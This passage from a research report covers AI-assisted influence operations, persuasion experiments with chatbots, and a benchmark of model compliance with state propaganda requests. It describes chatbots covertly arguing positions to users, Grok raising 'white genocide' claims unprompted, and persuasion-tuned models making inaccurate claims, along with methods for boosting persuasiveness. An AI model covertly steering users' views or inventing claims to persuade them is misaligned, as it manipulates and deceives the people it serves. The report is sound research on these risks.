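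Companies may not want to use this power. Jaffer predicted that some people would call removing propaganda sites "woke", and that Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, would refuse to police content. Grok draws heavily on X, and in ISD's test it surfaced posts by pro-Russian influencers. ISD left these posts out of its count because it could not tie them directly to state media.

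The US government has some influence over what companies let their chatbots say because it is both a regulator and a large customer. The White House has issued guidance on ideologically neutral AI for government use. A company that wants government contracts has a reason to consider how officials will see its chatbot's answers. A small country's government can complain about an answer, but it has much less to offer or withhold.

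Less is known about how the American government uses AI to influence foreigners. The White House openly publishes its war videos and AI-generated images, but covert programs would be harder to find. Most of the evidence on Chinese operations comes from American companies and universities, which look mainly for foreign operations, so it is a poor basis for judging which of the two countries does more in secret.

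Weak actors who run an open-weight model can decide what they write with it, but this gives them no control over the answers other people get from ChatGPT or DeepSeek.

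## Hired firms and lone operators

The Internet Research Agency had more than 80 employees on its American project. A language model can now do much of the writing they did, so a small firm, or even one person, might be able to run an operation of that size. Weak actors could then hire or build an operation that used to require a large organization. There is good evidence that they can produce the content, but much less evidence that anyone pays attention to it.

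### Writing without a staff

Olejnik ran his experiment with four small language models on ordinary hardware. The largest had about 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. The models wrote 11,520 political replies in eight assigned personas, ranging from an empathetic moderate to a sarcastic far-right extremist, and never refused.

The replies fitted their personas well, with each model averaging between 3.9 and 4.4 on a five-point scale. The choice of persona affected the scores more than the choice of model. All four models were small, so the experiment cannot show how much an operator with a free model would gain from a large commercial one.

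The models also became more extreme when answering someone who disagreed. Depending on the model, 42 to 64% of the far-left and far-right personas' replies to an ordinary post counted as extreme, compared with 69 to 85% of their replies to a counter-argument. This makes the models more useful for starting fights than for winning over skeptics. They were also bad at keeping to a requested length. Olejnik suggests that personas this consistent could reveal that a machine is writing.

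One of the four models, Qwen3-30B, scored all the replies, including its own, and no person scored any. It does not seem to have inflated the scores of its own replies, which were the lowest for fitting the persona. But a high score means only that Qwen3-30B rated a far-right persona as sounding far-right. The scores don't measure whether the replies would persuade anyone.

In experiments by Williams and colleagues, 2,340 participants judged whether election disinformation was written by a person or an AI model. For almost every model released since 2022, participants mistook its text for human writing more than half the time. Text from two of the models passed as human more often than text written by people. Most of the 13 models produced false stories when asked, and the few that refused also refused harmless questions about elections. The newest model in the study came out in April 2024,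 so current ones probably do at least as well. However, sounding human doesn't make propaganda persuasive, since plenty of human-written propaganda has failed to persuade.

### Influence as a service

Firms were selling influence operations before generative AI, and they adopted the technology early. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds actors from Russia, China, Iran, and Israel* lists an operation by the Israeli company STOIC among the five that OpenAI exposed in May 2024. According to Michigan Public, the operation used AI to write articles and comments and to invent biographies for fake accounts, and some of its activity concerned elections in India. Like the other four, it reached few people.

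A year later, another operator delegated more of the work to AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that ran more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. The service used Anthropic's model Claude to write the posts and to decide whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore other people's posts. The Internet Research Agency had needed day and night shifts of "specialists" for this work.

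Anthropic reports that the operation "engaged with" tens of thousands of real accounts. This probably means that the fake accounts liked or replied to posts from that many real people, which does not show how many of them noticed. No post went viral, but that is not clear evidence of failure, because the operator seems to have preferred a steady presence to going viral and mostly promoted moderate opinions.

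Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) names two larger companies. One is LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France that ran about 70 fake local news sites, each with a matching account on X, and more than 250 other accounts that commented on the articles. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for readers on six continents. The agency sometimes had Claude rewrite the same news story with opposite political slants for different audiences.

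The other company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri in Istanbul, sold access to a platform for manipulating Malaysian politics. The platform combined census and electoral data on all 222 parliamentary constituencies with about 1,000 fake X accounts, a fake news site and invented dossiers about an opposition politician. Fifteen years ago a client would have needed programmers, data analysts and writers for this. The company used Claude for much of that work.

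Neither company seems to have found a real audience. Most of LKM's articles drew little visible response. Anthropic rated both operations 2 on the Breakout Scale and found no sign that either had spread beyond its own accounts and websites. Anthropic says it stopped LKM's network early, so the network might have grown with more time. But by then the network already had 70 sites and thousands of articles, whereas DCWeekly's Russian operators had reached members of Congress with one site and a story about yachts.

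The same report argues that AI has "leveled the playing field" between small criminal groups and states in hacking. There is less reason to expect this in influence operations, because a fake newspaper achieves nothing until people choose to read it, while a hacker with a working password needs no one's cooperation. Anthropic found that the influence operations with the widest real reach used state media, including radio and global television, and a small firm cannot easily buy a national broadcaster.

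### Operators working alone

Anthropic also describes one person in Gaibandha, a rural district of Bangladesh, who mass-produced false news in Bengali. The stories favored the Awami League, which lost power in the 2024 uprising, and accused its opponents of being foreign agents. The operator wrote software that used Claude to generate headlines, stories and picture descriptions in fixed batches, to be turned into videos for Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. It produced at least 300 invented stories and 1,500 headlines. The operator, who boasted that "no one knows the news is fake," aimed the videos at villagers who read little.

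A person working alone in Kenya used Claude to write batches of 50 posts that looked like the opinions of ordinary citizens. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others claimed that the opposition was falling apart. The operator used the same template to advertise shops. Anthropic thinks the work may have served the ruling coalition but does not know who ordered it.

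Anthropic rated the Kenyan operation 1 because it never spread beyond its own fake accounts and paid influencers. It gave the Bangladeshi one a 3, higher than it rated either company. Videos matching that operation's output appeared on several channels and platforms, but Anthropic found no evidence of an audience beyond those channels. The rating therefore reflects in how many places the videos appeared, and it is unclear how many villagers watched or believed them.

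A lone operator may still have powerful backers. Anthropic found one person using Claude to run a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, the Islamist movement, with about 300 fake influencer accounts. This person also wrote testimony for two speakers to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic linked the campaign with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. AI may have reduced the number of staff the UAE needed, but the case does not show that a person without a government's money or contacts could do the same.

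### Seven invented journalists

Of the hired operations, Bogus Bylines has the best-documented access to real readers, which it gained by placing articles in real news outlets. OpenAI described and named this Iranian operation on the day it exposed Dark Clark. The operators invented at least seven freelance journalists, most of them supposedly American, and submitted articles under their names. OpenAI found almost 100 published articles in about a dozen outlets.

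*Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes how the operators gave ChatGPT a draft, asked it to check the text against a particular outlet's rules for contributors, and then had it write the email to the editor. The personas had social media profiles, and ChatGPT wrote a professional biography for one persona. An editor who searched for a name could find earlier articles and several accounts that seemed to confirm the writer existed.

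Some editors did not search. The Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida, published a column by "Ervin B. Hoskins" about the war with Iran. The column came from PeaceVoice, an organization that had supplied the paper with opinion articles for years and did not know that Hoskins was invented. The publisher trusted PeaceVoice and found the column thoughtful. Other articles appeared on Daily Kos, an American political site where members can post without an editor's approval. The arguments in such articles could be perfectly legitimate, as Mina points out, but readers were wrong about who was making them.

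Some outlets promoted the articles on their own pages, and one of these outlets had almost two million Facebook followers, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026). No fake account in the operation had nearly as many. Yet Johnson reports that the articles often drew few comments or reactions. Opinion columns rarely get many, so this is only weak evidence that few people read the articles.

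The operators also posted comments on social media, including more than two dozen series of hostile replies to Iran International, a Persian-language television channel based in Britain. These got a few likes each, many from the operation's own accounts. OpenAI rated the articles 4 and the comments 2, although the same people had used the same model for both.

| Operation | Who ran it | Known output | Breakout Scale |
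|---|---|---|---|
| LKM Company | Advertising agency in France | At least 8,913 articles on its own sites | 2 |
| BBS Bilisim | Technology company in Istanbul | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | 2 |
| Pro-Awami League videos | One person in Bangladesh | At least 300 invented stories | 3 |
| Pro-government posts | One person in Kenya | Batches of 50 posts | 1 |
| Bogus Bylines articles | Unknown operators in Iran | Almost 100 articles in real outlets | 4 |

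The operation with the highest rating published the least. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) dates the articles from July 2025 to October 2026, which is about six a month, with more after the war began. One competent freelancer could have written that many without AI. ChatGPT probably helped mainly by letting Persian speakers write English that an American editor would accept, without having to find and trust that freelancer.

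A poor exile group could copy this method at almost no cost. It could also submit articles under its members' real names, and many editors would welcome them. The Iranian operators needed false names because American editors would have treated an article from Tehran very differently.

### What paid creators want from AI

Investigators at AI companies mainly look for deception, so their reports contain a great deal of it. *Generative Propaganda*, by Daepp, Cuevas, Ness and colleagues, instead draws on interviews with 72 people in India and Taiwan around the two countries' 2024 elections. The Indian participants included people who make political content for a living, such as consultants, influencers and advertisers, as well as journalists and fact-checkers. In Taiwan the researchers interviewed only people who track and counter propaganda.

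The Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade voters and saw little need to fool them. They often made the use of AI obvious, with a label, a watermark or a cartoonish style, because a client whose fake is exposed can face legal trouble and embarrassment. Much of the material praised the client's candidate instead of attacking a rival. The technology reporter Nilesh Christopher told the researchers that deepfakes in India had ended up with two uses, contacting voters and making political jokes.

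Creators valued AI because it saved them work when turning one message into several languages, or a text into audio and video. Some participants also described using AI to reword a message many times, so that the copies looked like the separate opinions of many people and neither readers nor software noticed the repetition. This deceives readers about how popular an opinion is, even if every statement in the posts is true. Taiwan's fact-checkers and officials considered this kind of deception a larger part of the problem than fake pictures of events.

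These interviews may make the trade look more honest than it is. A consultant has little reason to tell a researcher about forging a recording, and anyone who does such work regularly might not agree to an interview. The legal and reputational risks hold back people who live in the country and have a business to protect, but matter much less to a firm in Istanbul that works on Malaysia, or to operators in Iran who pose as Americans.

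Daepp and colleagues argue that these social limits explain the small number of deepfakes better than the difficulty of reaching people, which Simon and Altay stress. But that argument fits actors like Indian parties, which already have an audience and worry about their reputation. An anonymous website has no reputation to lose, so the difficulty of finding an audience explains its case better.

### Posting for advertising income

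Some people post political material only because it pays. In 2016, young people in Veles, a town in North Macedonia, ran more than 100 websites about American politics, mostly in favor of Donald Trump, for advertising revenue. Some had tried content for the left and found it earned less. They wrote or copied every article without generative AI.

Platforms have since made this business easier by paying some popular users directly. In November 2025, X began showing where accounts were based, and it listed several that posed as American Trump supporters as being in countries such as Nigeria and Bangladesh. These locations can be wrong, and they do not show whether the owners used AI or wanted money. But a payment too small to interest most Americans can be a good income in a poor country, and people there can use a language model to write like Americans.

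People who post for money are the clearest case of individuals gaining from AI without an organization behind them, but they gain little influence power. They repeat whatever their audience already likes, and change sides if the other side pays better. The political benefit goes to whichever causes are popular. Iran may have gained this way during the 2026 war, if the owners of the pro-Iranian accounts on X were after money, as ISD thought possible. An unpopular or obscure cause, such as a separatist movement few foreigners have heard of, would get no such help.

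### Who buys

A small party or exile movement that cannot build a network of fake accounts might be able to rent one from a hired firm, as Anthropic points out. Cheaper production should lower these firms' prices if enough of them compete. But when the client or beneficiary can be identified, it is usually a government or a ruling party.

The New York Times reported in June 2024 that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had paid STOIC about $2 million for a campaign aimed partly at American lawmakers. The ministry denied this. The reported sum is less than two months of Project Lakhta's 2016 budget. BBS Bilisim's platform received a request for a million artificial views for the account of Malaysia's sitting prime minister, although this does not show that he ordered them. The company also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success. LKM's articles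 about the Democratic Republic of Congo usually took the government's side in its conflict with Rwanda, but they made up less than 4% of LKM's articles. Anthropic found no evidence that any government directed the work.

Ghana's ruling party had similar support before the December 2024 election. NewsGuard found 171 accounts on X that appeared to use ChatGPT to praise the party's presidential candidate, Mahamudu Bawumia, and insult his main opponent, John Mahama. It is unclear who ran them. Mahama won by a wide margin, so the network cannot have decided the election, though it could have gained Bawumia a few votes.

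The Bangladeshi operation is the only one of these that clearly served a party out of power, and Anthropic found no proof that the party had paid for it. Governments may have more money and more use for such services. Small clients may also be buying from firms too small for anyone to investigate.

Hiring a firm also hides the client. Anthropic could name LKM and BBS Bilisim but not the customers who paid them. OpenAI wrote that Bogus Bylines resembled "a commercial actor running a for-hire influence campaign", and could not say who was behind it. OpenAI also thought that Stop News, a Russian operation aimed at Africa and Britain, looked like the work of a marketing company. This secrecy is most useful to a client with enemies and a reputation to protect, and of no use to a little-known group that wants publicity.

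Clients cannot easily tell what they are getting. The people behind Bogus Bylines used ChatGPT to prepare figures on their success that counted views of the posts they had commented on instead of views of their comments. An unread reply to a famous person's post could add a million views. OpenAI called the figures misleading. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes Chinese operators who also used ChatGPT to write and polish work reports. BBS Bilisim's dashboards showed millions of views that nobody outside the company could check.

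AI makes impressive reports as cheap as propaganda, so a small movement could easily spend its savings on the wrong firm.

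## Experiments: does a better model buy more persuasion?

Clients of influence firms rarely learn whether a campaign changed anyone's mind. Researchers can measure this by trying to persuade one group of people, leaving another alone, and comparing the two groups' opinions afterwards. Experiments that compare models also help show who gains influence from AI. If larger models persuade much better, the companies and governments that can afford them gain the most, but if a small open-weight model can be made to persuade almost as well, weak actors can have nearly the same tool.

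Much of the evidence comes from teams led by Kobi Hackenburg of the University of Oxford, usually with colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

### Single messages

In the early experiments, people simply read texts. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 8,221 Americans from December 2021, a year before ChatGPT. The researchers took six articles from covert Russian and Iranian campaigns and used OpenAI's GPT-3 to write new articles on the same subjects. Participants then said whether they agreed with each article's main claim, for example that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians.

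Among people who had not read an article on the subject, 24.4% agreed with the claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. When a fluent English speaker improved the instructions and the researchers counted only the best of three texts on each subject, agreement rose to 52.7%. A small group with one good editor could therefore match the professionals, at least in the minutes after someone had read the article. Many participants had probably never thought about some of these claims, which made persuasion easier.

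Larger models made this kind of writing only slightly more persuasive. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested 720 messages written by 24 models on ten American political issues, in an experiment with 25,982 participants. The leading models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Their slight advantage seemed to come from staying coherent and on topic, which a fairly small model can already do. An operation that publishes posts and articles would therefore gain little from paying for the largest model.

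### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Model size might matter more in a conversation, because a chatbot can answer objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which Simon discusses, tested this with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues.

Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final agreement between these people and a control group that no chatbot had tried to persuade. An effect of 9 points means that average agreement was 9 points higher, not that 9% of people changed sides.

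The researchers measured a model's size by the amount of computing used to train it. A simple formula describes the overall trend:

effect = a + 1.59 × log₁₀(C)

Here C is the amount of computing and a is a constant. Ten times as much computing adds 1.59 points (plausible range 1.07 to 2.13), and twice as much adds about half a point. To gain one point through size alone, a developer would need more than four times as much computing.

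Even this modest trend was hard to see among the commercial models, because each company trains its models differently. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, probably much larger models, had effects of 10.5 and 9.1. Hackenburg and colleagues also compared several other ways to make a chatbot more persuasive.

| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
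| Ten times the computing | 1.6 |
| A hundred times the computing | 3.2 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | 3.5 |
| Post-training for persuasion, open-weight models | 2.3 |
| Post-training for persuasion, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instructions to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personalization | 0.4 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |

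Post-training is further training that shapes how a finished model behaves. In the most successful method, a chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, from about 6 points to 9. The small model was then at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, whose training had probably taken about 50 times as much computing. The overall trend implies that gaining those three points through size alone would have required nearly 80 times as much computing.

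This is the best experimental evidence that weak actors can catch up, since a model that small can run on a laptop. But the small model relied on the second model, which a small group might not be able to get. The second model was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 earlier conversations in which the researchers recorded how people's opinions changed. A state or a large firm could pay for that many conversations, but most exile groups could not. According to the January 2023 forecast, such records would favor well-funded propagandists. That advantage would shrink if someone published a model already trained to persuade.

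Cheaper methods gave mixed results. In the British study, training models to imitate earlier successful conversations made no detectable difference. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller test, in which 835 people read texts instead of chatting. In that test, training an 8-billion-parameter model on persuasive writing increased its persuasive effect, while GPT-4's texts worked no better than neutral ones.

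### Personal data added little

Experiments have found little benefit from using personal data to tailor arguments to each individual, which many people fear AI will do. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models the participant's starting opinion and reasons and, in some versions, details such as age and party. This personalization added 0.43 points of persuasion on average, and no version added more than one point. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) had earlier found no detectable benefit from tailoring GPT-4's written messages. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear benefit either. It also found that interactive messages weren't clearly better than a generic one, which conflicts with the British result on conversations.

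These findings suggest that personal data, an asset weak actors lack, is less valuable than it seemed. GoLaxy's 23 million household records from Taiwan may do little to improve the wording of a message. They could still help an operator decide whom to contact, but none of these experiments tested that. GoLaxy also tracks what people argue about online, which may be more useful than knowing their age and party.

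### More claims, less accuracy

Chatbots tended to be more persuasive when they made more factual claims, with each additional claim associated with about 0.3 points of extra effect. Models told to use facts and evidence were more persuasive than models that tried moral appeals or storytelling.

To measure accuracy, Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI model with web search rate 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. Professional fact-checkers gave similar ratings to a sample. The researchers counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate, but the share fell when models were pushed to be more persuasive. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts reduced its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive features would have a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims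 would be inaccurate.

The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making many claims quickly. When the researchers told one model to invent information, its output contained more false claims but was no more persuasive. A movement with a true story therefore doesn't need to lie to persuade people, but if it uses a chatbot to tell that story, it has to check what the chatbot adds.

### The leading models compared

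*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 Americans and seven models released in 2025. The chatbots argued about raising the minimum wage and about letting immigrants without legal status pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Here the effect is the increase in the share of participants who supported the chatbot's side, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, so the figures are not comparable with the British ones.

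In the first experiment, conversations with four models raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign-style video. Only months earlier, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had found in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that older Claude models were about as persuasive as campaign advertising. The conversations lasted longer than a 30-to-60-second video, which may explain part of the newer chatbots' larger effect.

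The second experiment, in November 2025, compared the newest models from four companies. Some were told only to persuade the participant, while others were also told to rely on information.

| Model | Overall effect (points) | Simple instructions | Information instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
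| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Claude came first and Grok last on both issues. The overall figures are uncertain by several points, but on the minimum wage, Claude's lead over Grok, 16.7 to 10.7, is too large to attribute to chance. The best model therefore has an advantage. But GPT-5 with simple instructions did as well as Claude with information instructions, so a user who tests a few instructions can gain more than one who switches to the top-ranked model. Chen and colleagues also found that citing sources and numbers was not associated with persuasion, contrary to the British finding. They tested only two issues, and one or both results may depend on the models and topics.

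Anyone could pay to use these models, and the models almost always followed instructions. Across the two experiments, a chatbot declined to argue its side in only one conversation. A small party could therefore use the most persuasive model of 2025 for about the same price per message as a ministry, as long as the company did not object to the customer or the cause.

### Beating professional persuaders

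Rich actors can also hire talented people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots against human persuaders in text conversations about British policy. The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. It also included professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations before the study.

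| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after practicing against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The chatbots won mainly by writing more. They sent replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a chatbot to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Participants also could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up, so an operator who didn't care about accuracy lost almost nothing by it within the conversation.

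*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined earlier studies and found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. It covered few studies, and their results varied widely with the setting. The contest with the debaters used newer models and long conversations, so it better indicates how persuasive a current chatbot can be with someone willing to talk to it.

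Hackenburg and colleagues think persuasive AI could either spread power or concentrate it. If it becomes cheap and widely available, small charities and activists could compete with richer rivals. But large companies, campaigns and states may get the best systems first, and the firms that build the models could decide which positions the models will argue for. The chatbots in these experiments were commercial products, while the canvassers cost £140 an hour. A group that could never have afforded canvassers gains more from such a chatbot than a government that already employs them.

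### Signing and giving

Most sponsors want people to act, and a message's effect on opinions is a poor guide to its effect on behavior. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive messages from the organization behind the petition.

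People who talked with the persuasive chatbot were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than a control group in the first experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the second. They also gave slightly more of their study bonus to the organization. In the experiment comparing AI with canvassers, a chatbot got people to donate 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than the canvassers did. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

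Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the chatbot's effect on opinions was almost uncorrelated with its effect on signatures (correlation 0.05). Arguing with facts was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get signatures. A model's rank in an opinion experiment is therefore a poor predictor of how many people it would get to act.

The chatbots changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the petition, but gained signatures mostly from people who did. This could help a small movement with many quiet sympathizers, which needs to get them to act more than it needs converts. But signing a petition takes a minute, and no chatbot experiment has tested anything as risky as joining a protest in a dictatorship, which can lead to prison.

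### Reaching people first

Chen and colleagues divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Most experiments measure only acceptance, because the researchers pay people to receive the message. After including the cost of reaching people, Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. Persuading 10,000 voters would therefore cost $480,000 to $740,000. They also thought campaigns would find it much harder to get large numbers of people to talk to a chatbot than to show them advertisements.

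Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, makes a related argument about digital content. A message's total effect is roughly the number of people it reaches multiplied by its average effect on each. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. In the American benchmark, Claude's effect was only about 1.6 times Grok's. An actor that can afford advertising, or whose videos people choose to share, can easily make up for a weaker model.

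The owner of a popular chatbot seems to have little trouble reaching people, because millions already talk to it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much influence this gives. They built their own chatbot service, using models from DeepSeek and Anthropic, and recruited 3,160 voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent four weeks getting to know the chatbot. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

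The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the question about paying everyone $1,500 a month had been a ballot measure, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the covert campaign by one point, which could be due to chance.

One reason was that the chatbot had few chances to raise the subject. The researchers had chosen basic income because it relates to everyday topics such as jobs and money, and they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the group, so the researchers added an economics story to the service, along with suggested economic topics. Even then, the subject never came up for 40% of the group, and it appeared in only 3.4% of conversations.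 Other subjects would have offered fewer openings, since the war in Iran came up in 0.7% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

The covert messages were also weak. Users who received more of them did not change their minds more, perhaps because a passing remark about basic income is much less persuasive than a full argument. The models could persuade people, though. When the researchers paid participants to discuss social media, a chatbot with similar covert instructions to praise it moved their views by 0.168 standard deviations.

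Even though the chatbot was restrained, its users were more likely than the control group to call it biased and less willing to recommend it. A company could make its chatbot push harder, but users would find that easier to detect, as they did when Grok raised claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

These results make an owner's secret influence over chatbot users look smaller than the survey experiments suggest, but not negligible. Velez and colleagues point out that a small effect could matter in a close election. They changed only the chatbot's instructions, while an owner could also train the model to persuade or choose which sources it uses. Their test also provides little evidence about people who ask a chatbot directly about a war or a candidate, since those users have raised the subject themselves. Such questions are uncommon, however. In late September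 2026, only about 0.5% of Americans' conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting.

### From paid surveys to influence operations

The comparisons between models probably carry over to influence operations better than the effect sizes do. If a small model writes nearly as persuasively as a large one in a survey, it should do so on a fake news site too. The experiment with DCWeekly's articles, in which AI rewrites persuaded readers about as well as the earlier copied texts, is consistent with this. But a 10-point shift in a survey does not predict what the same chatbot would achieve on X.

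Participants in the experiments were paid to take part. In the contest with the debaters, a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, while most fake accounts that OpenAI exposes get no reply. Operators could look for conversations in messaging apps, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that some covert operations already do so, but each person would still have to answer a stranger and keep talking. Operations that only publish text lose the advantage of conversation, although a 200-word message written by AI moved British participants by about 7 points immediately after they read it.

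Participants also heard only one side. A real audience hears from its own government, friends and news outlets, and perhaps from a rival's equally persuasive chatbot. The effects also fade, which matters most to an operation that wants to change a decision months away. In the 2025 study, about 40% of the initial effect remained a month after participants talked to GPT-4o. In the contest with the debaters, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An actor that can reach the same people repeatedly has an advantage that a better model can't replace.

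Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot persuaded equally well whether it said it was a person or an AI. Neither version claimed to speak for a hostile government or an armed group, sources that many people would be less willing to believe. The participants were mostly British and American, so the results may not apply to a Bengali-speaking village or a country at war.

Repeated posts are closer to what influence operations usually produce. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT reword messages that many accounts had copied word for word in two American disinformation campaigns. They then tested the copied and reworded posts on 1,200 people. Compared with a control group, participants who saw the reworded posts thought that more people believed the campaign's false story, but overall they were not more likely to believe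 it themselves. On most measures, rewording worked no better than copying, though the reworded posts did get past the researchers' software for detecting AI-written text.

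## Platforms, AI companies and governments as defenders

An AI company can read what people running an influence operation ask its chatbot to do, a platform can see which devices their accounts log in from, and a government can intercept messages and question suspects. These are generally stronger defenses than software that looks for AI-written text. Counter-capacity is the ability of these three defenders to detect, remove, expose or weaken an operation. American companies have much of this capacity, and the American government gave up a good part of its own in 2025.

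### What a ban achieves

When OpenAI or Anthropic finds an influence operation using its models, it closes the accounts and often publishes a report. After closing the Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines accounts, OpenAI also passed information to the authorities, according to Bot Mutiny.

The report probably harms the operators more than the ban does. They can open new accounts or switch to another company's model, and in most cases OpenAI had not seen the Dark Clark team use ChatGPT to create campaign material. But once the report was out, editors and school authorities knew what to look for. NPR notes that the report described campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

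In February 2026 OpenAI reported banning a user associated with Chinese law enforcement. That one user's activity revealed a well-resourced and carefully organized strategy for covert operations. The ban removed only that user, and colleagues presumably continued the work.

A company also cannot ban anyone from using an open-weight model that runs on the operator's own computer. How much this weakens the defense depends on whether open-weight models will carry out requests that other models refuse.

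### Which models refuse

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested in July 2026 whether 17 models from eight companies would write social media content promoting claims from outlets and official accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran. The researchers' monitoring system collects about a million items a week from these sources. Software extracts the claims, scores how harmful each would be if it were false and widely believed, and discards those that a fact-check finds true. Each week the researchers draw 50 of the remaining claims and ask every model, in four different ways, for content promoting them. The requests do not mention disinformation or the claim's origin.

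Another model then judges the replies, counting a reply as compliance if it repeats the claim at full strength or makes it worse. The judge agreed with human raters in 92.3% of the cases they checked. The researchers also tried 50 uncontroversial facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics, and 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as the army's violent suppression of the Tiananmen Square protests.

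| Model (selected) | Complied with state claims (%) | Complied with harmless claims (%) | Complied with claims critical of China (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.0 | 70 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13.2 | 70 | 83 |
| Kimi K3 | 25.3 | 88 | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 95 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.7 | 96 | 41 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63.8 | 98 | 90 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.5 | 91 | 86 |
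| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 66.6 | 96 | 18 |
| GLM 5.2 | 75.6 | 99 | 92 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.3 | 97 | 97 |
| Ministral 14B | 90.7 | 96 | 98 |

A model can score low without refusing. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post every time but toned down the claim in about a third of its replies. The three Ministral models, from the French company Mistral, added harmful details of their own in more than 60% of replies. Mistral's smallest model complied almost as often as its largest.

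The four most compliant models, Gemma and the three Ministrals, are all open-weight. If Claude refuses an operator's request, the operator can download one of them for free, and the persuasion experiments suggest that a small model's posts would be nearly as persuasive. Refusals therefore mainly hinder operators who are careless or who need a leading model for something else, such as programming.

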